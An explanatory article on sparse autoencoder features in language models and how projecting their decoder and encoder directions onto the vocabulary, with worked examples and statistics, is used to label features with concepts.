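# Sparse autoencoder features and the vocabulary: how projections onto tokens link features to concepts

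## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. At each word, that activity is a long list of numbers, which the SAE rewrites as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the sum, and an activation at each word, which measures how strongly the feature is present there. Some features correspond closely to something a person would recognise. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one for Arabic script in a very small model, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

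SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks as well as what they output. SAE features, which may number in the millions, have no labels, so a person or another program has to work out what each one represents. One method that takes little compute is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next words, and see which words score highest. How well this method names a feature depends on how a language model turns text into a prediction, and on where in that process the SAE is applied.

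### From text to the next token

The language models discussed here are autoregressive transformers. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Tokens may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can handle. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) puts typical vocabulary sizes at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens.

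The model first replaces each token with a vector from an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The vector's length, d (768 to 8,192 in Guha's range), is far smaller than the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which notes that the stream is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing of its own.

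Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. First, its attention heads add information from earlier positions, so the vector at "bank" can receive information from "river" five words back. Then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

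After the last layer, the model has to turn a vector of length d into one score per vocabulary token. It normalises the vector (roughly, it rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which again holds one vector per token. The scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole step in a line, where $h_L$ is the final residual stream and LN the normalisation:

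$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

A token's logit is therefore the dot product of the normalised residual stream and that token's vector in $W_U$, and it is high when the two point in roughly the same direction. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

The word "unembedding" is slightly misleading, since the unembedding matrix does not invert the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" should produce a high logit for "Obama", whereas a true inverse would produce "Barack" again.

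Many models nevertheless use one matrix for both jobs, a design called tied embeddings. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that GPT-2 and Gemma do this, while Pythia and Llama 3 use separate matrices. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not. Smaller models are generally more likely to tie them. For example, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 models as tied and the larger DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

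In a tied model, the vectors in $W_U$ also describe input tokens, so a match between a feature and a token could reflect either role. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied matrix had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The two versions had slightly different training data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering (0.637 against 0.507). So a tied matrix is mostly an output matrix that also serves as an input matrix, which is reassuring for reading features through $W_U$.

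### Why single neurons are hard to read

An obvious way to look for meaning inside the model is to run a lot of text through it, collect the passages on which a single neuron fires, and see what they have in common. This sometimes works, but often the neuron is polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and no sensible label covers all four.

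The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and that there are far more useful concepts than dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but if a little overlap is acceptable, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, others look slightly present too. If each concept is rare, however, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. A neuron is one axis of this space, and it fires for all the concepts whose directions have some component along it.

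Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network small enough to check can store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial data with 20 features of decreasing importance, compressed it to 5 dimensions with a matrix $W$, and trained the network to recover the original as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than five.

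That demonstration used a toy model, and the paper describes it as very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

Superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different features. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing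 is in superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies words with several meanings as another cause. A neuron that fires for both the river bank and the savings bank counts as polysemantic on standard measures, yet most such neurons simply track the written word.

An SAE assumes that a model's activations are approximately sums of a few directions out of many, so it can still work even if superposition doesn't explain every neuron that responds to unrelated inputs.

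### The autoencoder

To build an SAE, researchers choose one spot in the model, run a great deal of text through it, and record the activation vector $x$ at that spot for every token. The spot is often the residual stream after a particular layer, though Bricken and colleagues used the 512 neurons in the MLP of their one-layer model. They then train a second network to reproduce $x$ by way of a much longer vector $f(x)$:

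$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$. The feature's activation is the dot product of this direction with $x$, plus a bias, or zero if that sum is negative. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's decoder direction, $d_i$. An active feature adds $d_i$, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If only features 7 and 90 are active on some token, with activations 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $3d_7 + 0.5d_{90} + b_{dec}$. A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, begin training with the two equal, but each can change separately after that.

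Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more faithful. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the size of the activations and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by making them all tiny and all the decoder directions correspondingly long. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

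Later designs mostly change how features switch off. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, use a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no L1 penalty. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature a learned threshold below which it is off, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU for their SAEs on Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The decoder is the same in all of these designs, so any method that works on decoder directions still applies.

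The researcher chooses the number of features, or dictionary size, in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Gao and colleagues measured how such errors affect a model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

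The number of features in an SAE does not by itself show that superposition is real, because an SAE with 34 million decoder columns has 34 million directions whatever the language model is doing. Guha takes the millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, in a space with far fewer dimensions, as direct evidence of superposition. The better evidence is that many of the directions are interpretable, and that intervening on them changes the model's output in the expected way.

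Many of the columns also belong to dead features, which never activate over a large sample. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found that about 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. A dead feature has no example texts to read, but it still has a decoder direction.

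### Two questions about an unlabelled feature

At the end of training, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is just 34M/31164353, column 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, and its position there is arbitrary. The loss consists of squared errors and a sparsity penalty. It includes no words or concepts, so any label has to come from later investigation.

That investigation can produce an activation-based description of when the feature activates, usually drawn from the texts on which it is most active. It can also produce an output-based description of how the feature affects the model's output, drawn from the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides existing methods in the same way, into input-based and output-based.

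The text that activates a feature and the output it promotes can suggest different concepts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. Describing the feature by only one of these would be misleading, but the two make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

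When a feature's effect on the output matches the text it activates on, the match is informative because training doesn't guarantee it. Bricken and colleagues note that the SAE is trained only on activations, not on their downstream effects, so it could in theory learn patterns in the text that the language model doesn't use. If a feature that activates on Arabic script also raises the probability of Arabic characters, that is independent support for the label.

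The vocabulary is a natural place to look for the output side of a feature. In next-token training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, so a layer can lower the loss only by changing logits, either at the same position or, through attention, at later ones. Each logit that $W_U$ produces also corresponds to a token that a person can read, whereas directions in the residual stream have no labels.

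The final residual stream is a sum, and multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over sums, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum of contributions from each attention head, each MLP and the original embedding. Normalisation complicates this slightly because its scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the factor is usually treated as a constant. Similarly, multiplying a feature's decoder direction by $W_U$ gives one number per token, without running the model.

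This captures the direct effect, the part of a feature's contribution that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. The total effect also includes those layers' responses to the feature, and measuring it requires an intervention. One can set the feature's activation to zero and observe what changes (ablation), or set it to a chosen value and see what the model writes (steering).

In a one-layer model the difference is small, since only the normalisation stands between the MLP's output and the unembedding. It can be larger for the large SAEs, because later layers can transform a feature's contribution before it reaches $W_U$. Templeton and colleagues placed theirs halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. Gao and colleagues placed theirs five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, at a layer they hoped would be rich in features but not specialised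 in next-token prediction. Both reasons favour layers that are less directly tied to the vocabulary.

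## How is a feature projected onto the vocabulary?

The projection began as a way to inspect a model's intermediate predictions. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens. A model normally multiplies its residual stream by the unembedding matrix once, after the last layer. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist applied the matrix after every layer and looked at which tokens scored highest.

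The middle layers often produced wrong but sensible predictions. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early predictions included "enormous" and "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one prediction was "oreceptor", but later layers predicted the correct "oregressive".

It isn't obvious that this should work. As the post points out, each layer could rotate the whole residual stream before doing anything else to it. The model could still make exactly the same predictions, but multiplying an intermediate vector by $W_U$ would give nonsense. The post gives two reasons why real models don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the existing contents alone is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are reasons to expect layers to share roughly the same set of directions,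 but they don't guarantee it.

nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. It succeeded, but "plasma" reached the top of the logit lens only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried some record of the word before that.

### From predictions to weights

The logit lens needs a text to run the model on, but the same multiplication can also be applied to the model's weights, which are the same for every text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues multiplied each MLP neuron's output vector by the token matrix and had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens. For one vector in GPT-2, these included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda",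 "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

The students could match 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%. So much of the readability is real, although people also find some patterns in noise.

When Geva and colleagues projected the whole output of an MLP layer in GPT-2, the share of tokens that fitted a concept fell to about 12%, not counting function words and punctuation. That output is the sum of contributions from 3,072 neurons, and it is much harder to interpret than the individual contributions. An SAE also splits such a vector into parts, but is designed to give cleaner parts than neurons do.

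Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to all of a transformer's weight matrices, including the vectors that determine when a neuron fires. By 2023 people were trying it on SAE features. A post about the small open model Pythia-70M, *really strong features found in residual stream* (2023), reports that the logit lens had not always made sense for about 600 earlier features from an MLP layer. The author then found more than 3,000 features in the residual stream, where ablation had strong and intuitive effects. The post was written quickly, before any comparison with baselines.

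*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) set out the form of the method that later papers cite. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats vocabulary projection as one of six standard ways to find out what a model's components do, alongside probing and causal attribution.

### Computing the logit weights

For an SAE on the residual stream, the calculation takes a feature's decoder direction $d_i$, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

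$$\ell_i = W_U \, \text{LN}(d_i)$$

The result $\ell_i$ has one entry, a logit weight, for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the entries gives the token list. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses this formula and keeps the top 20 tokens. One matrix multiplication computes the logit weights for every feature in the dictionary, including dead ones.

An SAE trained on MLP neurons needs one more step, because its decoder directions have one entry per neuron and do not live in the residual stream. The missing link is $W_{down}$, the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. Multiplying it by $d_i$ gives a weighted sum of those vectors, the same ones that Geva and colleagues read one at a time. In the notation used here, the formula of Bricken and colleagues is

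$$\ell_i = W_U \, L \, \pi \, W_{down} \, d_i$$

where $\pi$ subtracts the mean of the vector and $L$ is a diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling in the normalisation. An SAE can also work on the output of an attention block or of a whole MLP block. Those outputs are already in the form that the block adds to the residual stream, so the first formula applies.

The two formulas treat the normalisation differently, and neither is exact. In GPT-2, the final normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The divisor depends on the whole residual stream, so it can't be computed from a single decoder direction, which is only one part of that stream.

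One response is to leave out the normalisation, as Dar and colleagues do, arguing that it changes only the magnitude of an update and not its direction. The division does preserve direction, but subtracting the mean and applying the gains can both change it and so reorder the tokens. Geva and colleagues also left the normalisation out of their main analysis, then checked that their findings held with it included.

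Bricken and colleagues keep the mean subtraction and treat the scaling as fixed. Arad and colleagues apply the normalisation to the decoder direction by itself, as does *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). Apart from the bias, the two approaches differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every token, so they rank the tokens for a single feature almost identically. Comparisons between features can differ, because normalising each direction separately removes any difference in length between decoder directions.

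Liu and Deng tested whether normalising each feature separately distorts rankings. In Gemma-2-9B, scores with and without normalisation had average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the layer, which suggests little distortion. However, these scores measured how features interact with attention heads, and Liu and Deng did not run the same check on token lists.

### A worked example

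Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five tokens, and a feature has the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the feature's logit weight for each token is the dot product of this direction with the token's vector in $W_U$. The vector for " cold" (the leading space is part of the token) is (2, 1, 0), so its logit weight is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.2. The last two columns of the table show how much the feature multiplies each token's odds relative to " the".

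| Token | Vector in $W_U$ | Logit weight | Factor at activation 1 | Factor at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cold" | (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 735 |
| " ice" | (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.1 | 8.2 | 545 |
| " the" | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| " run" | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| " bank" | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

If " cold" and " ice" are at the top of the list, one would guess that the feature relates to low temperatures. In a similar real example from Liu and Deng, the top ten tokens for a feature from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B include " freezer", " refrigeration", " ice" and " chilled".

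The factors in the table come from the softmax. Its total is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another, and the odds of token A against token B are $e^{z_A - z_B}$, where $z$ stands for a logit. A feature with activation $a$ adds $a\,\ell_A$ to the first logit and $a\,\ell_B$ to the second, so the new odds are

$$\frac{p'(A)}{p'(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \, e^{\,a(\ell_A - \ell_B)}$$

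Direct effects therefore add in logits and multiply in odds. If one active feature makes " cold" 9 times as likely relative to " the" and another makes it 4 times as likely, together they make it 36 times as likely. Geva and colleagues derived the same relation for neurons. They separated each token's static score, which depends only on the weights, from a coefficient that changes with the input. For an SAE feature, the logit weight is the static score and the activation is the coefficient.

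Tripling the activation cubes the factor, raising it from 9 to 735, while an activation of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 1.25. A feature's weak activations therefore have far less direct influence on the next token than its strong ones, so a token list mostly shows what happens when the feature is strongly active.

Even at activation 3, the feature multiplies the odds of " cold" over " ice" by only 1.35. It raises the scores of a group of related words together, and which of them scores highest depends almost entirely on the rest of the residual stream.

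A large factor may also change very little. If the other active features make " cold" a million times less likely than " the", an activation of 3 raises the odds to 735 in a million, and the model will still almost never write " cold". Bricken and colleagues list this as one of three ways in which logit weights could overstate a model's use of a feature. The other two are that the output weights may be too small to have an appreciable effect even when multiplied by the activations, and that the approximation of the normalisation may be poor.

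In the example, if the final normalisation divides the residual stream by 10, the factor of 735 at activation 3 shrinks to 1.9, but the order of the tokens stays the same. So a token list is more trustworthy as a ranking than as a measure of how much the feature matters.

### Where zero lies, and what to leave out

Only differences between logits matter, so the zero point of the logit weights is arbitrary. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero. A positive weight then means the feature raises the token's logit relative to the median token's. In the example the median is already zero, because " the", the middle token, has a weight of zero.

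A positive logit weight doesn't always make a token more likely, because the total in the softmax changes too. Geva and colleagues say that it does for neurons, which isn't quite right. A token gains probability only if its own factor, $e^{a\ell}$, is larger than the average factor over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose all five tokens start at 20%. At activation 1, the average factor is 3.9, and " cold" rises to 46% and " ice" to 41%, while " the" falls to 5% although its logit weight is zero. A token with a logit weight of 1 would also lose probability, because its factor is only 2.7.

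Bricken and colleagues also exclude tokens that are extremely rare or that the model never encounters. Training barely constrains the vectors of such tokens, so they can score highly by accident. Tokens with unusually long vectors cause a similar problem, because their dot products with many directions will be large.

However, filtering can remove useful evidence. Geva and colleagues found a small group of neurons in the upper layers that promote unlikely tokens, such as rare ones. These neurons were mostly active on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to infer, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. They suggest that these neurons pass on a prediction the model has already made, without changing its top candidates. If an SAE feature played the same role, removing rare tokens would remove the main clue to that role.

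Some features may be easier to understand from the tokens at the bottom of the list, which they suppress. Feature activations in the SAEs described so far are never negative, so an active feature always lowers the logit of a token with a negative logit weight relative to that of the median token. Bloom and Lin describe the whole distribution of logit weights with statistics such as skewness, which is large when the extreme values are mostly on one side.

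There is still some reason to start with the highest-scoring tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest neuron contributions whenever an MLP layer changed the leading candidate. Tokens that rose to first place and stayed there received an average score of 1.3 from these neurons. Tokens that fell from first place received 0.1, which suggests that other tokens overtook them and that nothing pushed them down directly. In the last two layers, however, some neurons pushed strongly against the leading token. These results are for neurons, and SAE features may not divide in the same way.

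### Direct effect and total effect

If the SAE reads the residual stream after the last layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding follow. A feature can then affect the output only through the path that the projection calculates, so its logit weights are nearly exact, up to scaling.

Earlier in the model, the feature's contribution travels to the end by more than one route. Write $h$ for the residual stream at the SAE's layer and $u(h)$ for everything that later layers add to it. Looking at a single token position, and leaving out attention to other positions, the final residual stream is $h + u(h)$. Adding the feature with activation $a$ changes it by

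$$a\,d_i + \big[\,u(h + a\,d_i) - u(h)\,\big]$$

The vocabulary projection measures only the first term, which is the direct effect. The bracketed term is the response of the later layers, and the two terms add up to the total effect at that position. The response can strengthen the direct effect, cancel it, or change it into a different effect. The response also depends on $h$, so it varies from text to text, whereas the projection gives a single list for all texts.

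Later layers can also use attention to copy information from the token where a feature is active to later tokens. A feature that is active on the word "not" may therefore matter mainly for what the model writes several tokens later, but its direct effect is only on the token immediately after "not".

The size of the error depends on how much the later layers do with the feature. The original logit lens can fail well past the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and proposes a trained replacement. That result concerns whole residual streams, not single features, but both uses assume that a direction means roughly the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end.

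Liu and Deng compared the projection with each feature's total effect. At each of several layers, they took 100 features with coherent token lists, ran the model on the text that most activates each feature, and set that feature's activation to zero. They then measured how much the logit of the first token on the feature's list changed. In Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40, which is close to the end. For comparison, they ablated a second feature at the same position, with a decoder direction of similar length but no coherent list. This changed the same token's logit by less than 0.05 at every layer tested.

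So when a feature has a readable list, the feature tends to affect the token at the top, even when most of the model's layers come after the feature. The test is fairly lenient, though. It measured the size of the change but not its sign, so it doesn't by itself show that the feature raises the token's logit. The comparison feature also had no particular reason to affect that token. Features without a coherent list, which were the majority in Gemma-2-9B, served only as comparisons.

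The calculation can include some of the later layers' response. *Query Lens* (2026) follows a feature through downstream modules and finds coherent tokens for some features that are unreadable with the plain logit lens.

### The encoder direction and the input tokens

Liu and Deng also project the encoder direction, which determines when a feature is active, onto the embeddings of the input tokens. With $e_i$ for the encoder direction and $W_E$ for the embedding matrix, the formula is

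$$r_i = W_E \, e_i$$

Each entry of $r_i$ measures how much a token's embedding, without context, would push the feature towards activating. Dar and colleagues had already done the equivalent for neurons by projecting the vector that determines how strongly a neuron fires. Ideally, a feature that activates on "Barack" and promotes " Obama" would have "Barack" at the top of the encoder's list and " Obama" at the top of the decoder's.

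This projection, by contrast, becomes less accurate in later layers. The residual stream starts out as the token's embedding, so in the first layers the embedding accounts for much of what the encoder responds to. Attention and MLPs add to the stream at every layer, and a feature deep in the model may respond mostly to those additions, which the projection leaves out.

In a model with tied embeddings, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the same matrix, so the two lists will be nearly identical if the feature's encoder and decoder directions are nearly parallel, leaving aside the normalisation. Liu and Deng compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions. In Gemma-2-9B, which has tied embeddings, the average was about 0.8 over most layers and about 0.55 in the early ones. It was substantially lower in Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, so the two projections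 can differ much more in that model.

Researchers who want a single description per feature usually use the decoder's list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated descriptions from all four combinations of encoder or decoder with embedding or unembedding, and chose the decoder with the unembedding because the unembedding variants scored better. The score measured how well a description fits the inputs that activate the feature, so it did not test which list best predicts the output.

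Liu and Deng point out that ablation can't show whether an encoder list is right. Setting a feature's activation to zero removes what the feature adds to the residual stream, but doesn't show what activated it. Testing the list requires giving the model the listed tokens and checking whether the feature activates.

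## How does a list of tokens become a concept?

A token list shows which tokens a feature promotes, but people usually want to know what the feature represents. In a typical example from Zhang and colleagues, one concludes that a feature encodes the concept of food because "Food" and "food" have high logit weights. Shu and colleagues define explaining a feature as choosing a set of words from the vocabulary that represents its meaning. Arad and colleagues likewise treat the top tokens as a faithful explanation of the feature's role.

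Inferring a concept from a list of tokens can go wrong in several ways. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a list of ten covers 0.02% of them and may not be typical of the rest. Any ten words also have many things in common, such as spelling, grammar or topic, and the reader has to guess which of these the model uses. Even a correct guess only describes what the model is likely to write next, and the feature may track something else. For instance, a feature that promotes closing brackets probably tracks whether there is an open bracket earlier in the text.

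Zhang and colleagues classify vocabulary projection as correlational evidence, useful mainly for generating hypotheses that causal methods can check. In practice, the hypothesis comes from a person reading the token list, a language model summarising it, or a statistical test.

### Reading a dashboard

Researchers often read token lists on a dashboard, a web page that collects information about one feature. According to *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Anthropic released dashboards for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall reproduced the design in the tool SAE Vis. The website Neuronpedia uses SAE Vis to publish dashboards for other models, and its search now covers more than 50 million features and other vectors.

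A typical dashboard lists the ten tokens with the highest logit weights ("positive logits") and the ten with the lowest ("negative logits"). It also has a histogram of the logit weights over the whole vocabulary, a histogram of the feature's activations, and texts in which colour marks the tokens where the feature is active. One or more short explanations, usually written by a language model, appear at the top.

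Some features are easy to read. The top tokens for one feature on Neuronpedia are " neurons" (3.47), " neuron" (3.05) and " neuronal" (2.27), followed by " hippocamp", " cortical" and other words from brain science. Neuronpedia's explanation, "references to neurons in brain-related contexts", matches the list. The most suppressed tokens include " Vend", "weather" and " Carnival", which have no obvious theme, and their weights are much smaller in magnitude (the lowest is −0.85). Bloom and Lin found that this is common and that lists rarely make sense at both ends.

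At one minute per dashboard, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 400 years to read 50 million dashboards, so language models write most of the labels.

### Asking a language model

Neuronpedia's original method prompts GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 with the texts that most activate a feature and the question of what the feature is about. Users can vote on the answer or add their own. The prompt doesn't include the token list, so the model's labels are based on activations even though they appear on the same page as the list.

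Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote output-based descriptions by giving GPT-4o mini the 50 most promoted and the 50 most suppressed tokens. They also tried adding the activating texts in two ways, either by putting the texts and tokens in the same prompt or by joining the two finished descriptions. Asking a language model to merge the descriptions into a single summary worked less well than either method.

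Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a similar combined prompt on Neuronpedia. His examples come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The old method had described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new prompt included the feature's top tokens, which were all cities, and the label became "cities".

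Another of Lin's examples shows why the token list can't replace the texts. For a feature from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the token after the most strongly activating one was always "8", so the new method labelled the feature "say 8". The tokens at the top of the feature's token list were unrelated to the number 8. The label came from a separate list in the prompt, which contained the tokens that followed the most strongly activating ones in the texts.

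Later prompts add more context. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) contains the five texts with the strongest activations, five random texts on which the feature is active, and the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens. It also includes the feature's layer as a rough guide to the kind of feature to expect, but instructs the labelling model to override that guide if the token list suggests otherwise. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) omits the token list and generates an explanation directly from the decoder direction.

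When a prompt includes both texts and tokens, it isn't clear from the label which of them it came from. A feature of Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia has the label "guidance on how to", and the labelling model was given the top ten tokens as well as the texts. The first of those tokens is " Contest", with a weight of only 0.07, and the bottom of the list is mostly unreadable fragments. The label almost certainly came from the texts, so it shouldn't count as a success for vocabulary projection.

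Language models also tend to give an answer when there is no clear pattern. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page includes an example for a feature of Gemma 3 27B whose top tokens are fragments in Arabic, Chinese, Telugu and Latin script. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was supposed to explain the feature in 3 to 20 words. Instead, it wrote hundreds of words of deliberation, tried several theories, and broke off at "Let's reconsider". Neuronpedia published the entire output as the explanation. A wrong label is harder to notice when it is short and plausible. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that was active on the word "growing" in "growing grim about the mouth". Its label described physical action or exertion, but the texts that most activated the feature suggested that the label was inaccurate.

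### The shape of the whole distribution

Bloom and Lin wanted a method that used the whole vocabulary and took less compute than asking a language model. They studied the SAE features of the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. This SAE has 24,576 features, each with a logit weight for every token.

For most features, a histogram of these weights looks roughly like a bell curve with a few outliers. The outliers on the right are often related words. For feature 6649, for example, they suggest statistics. Other features have a lopsided histogram or one with two humps. Bloom and Lin described these shapes with three standard measures. If $\mu$ is the mean of a feature's logit weights and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the other two are

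$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(\ell - \mu)^3}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}\,(\ell - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

The standard deviation measures how spread out the weights are. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, among the promoted tokens, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a normal distribution.

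If 50,000 weights follow a bell curve and we move 50 of them to ten standard deviations above the centre, the standard deviation rises by only 5%, but skewness goes from 0 to about 0.8 and kurtosis from 3 to about 11. High kurtosis with a low standard deviation therefore suggests that a feature promotes a small set of tokens. If a feature instead sorts the whole vocabulary into two groups, so that the weights form two equal bell curves with centres four of the original standard deviations apart, the overall standard deviation more than doubles and kurtosis falls to about 1.7.

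Bloom and Lin used the measures to distinguish several classes of feature, with names borrowed from earlier research on neurons:

| Class | Shape of the logit weights | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Medium standard deviation, high positive skewness | Promotes digits, words in capitals, or one form of verb |
| Prediction, very narrow | Low standard deviation, high kurtosis | Promotes closing brackets or closing quotation marks |
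| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis, often two humps | Separates tokens by leading space or capital letter |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a set of tokens |

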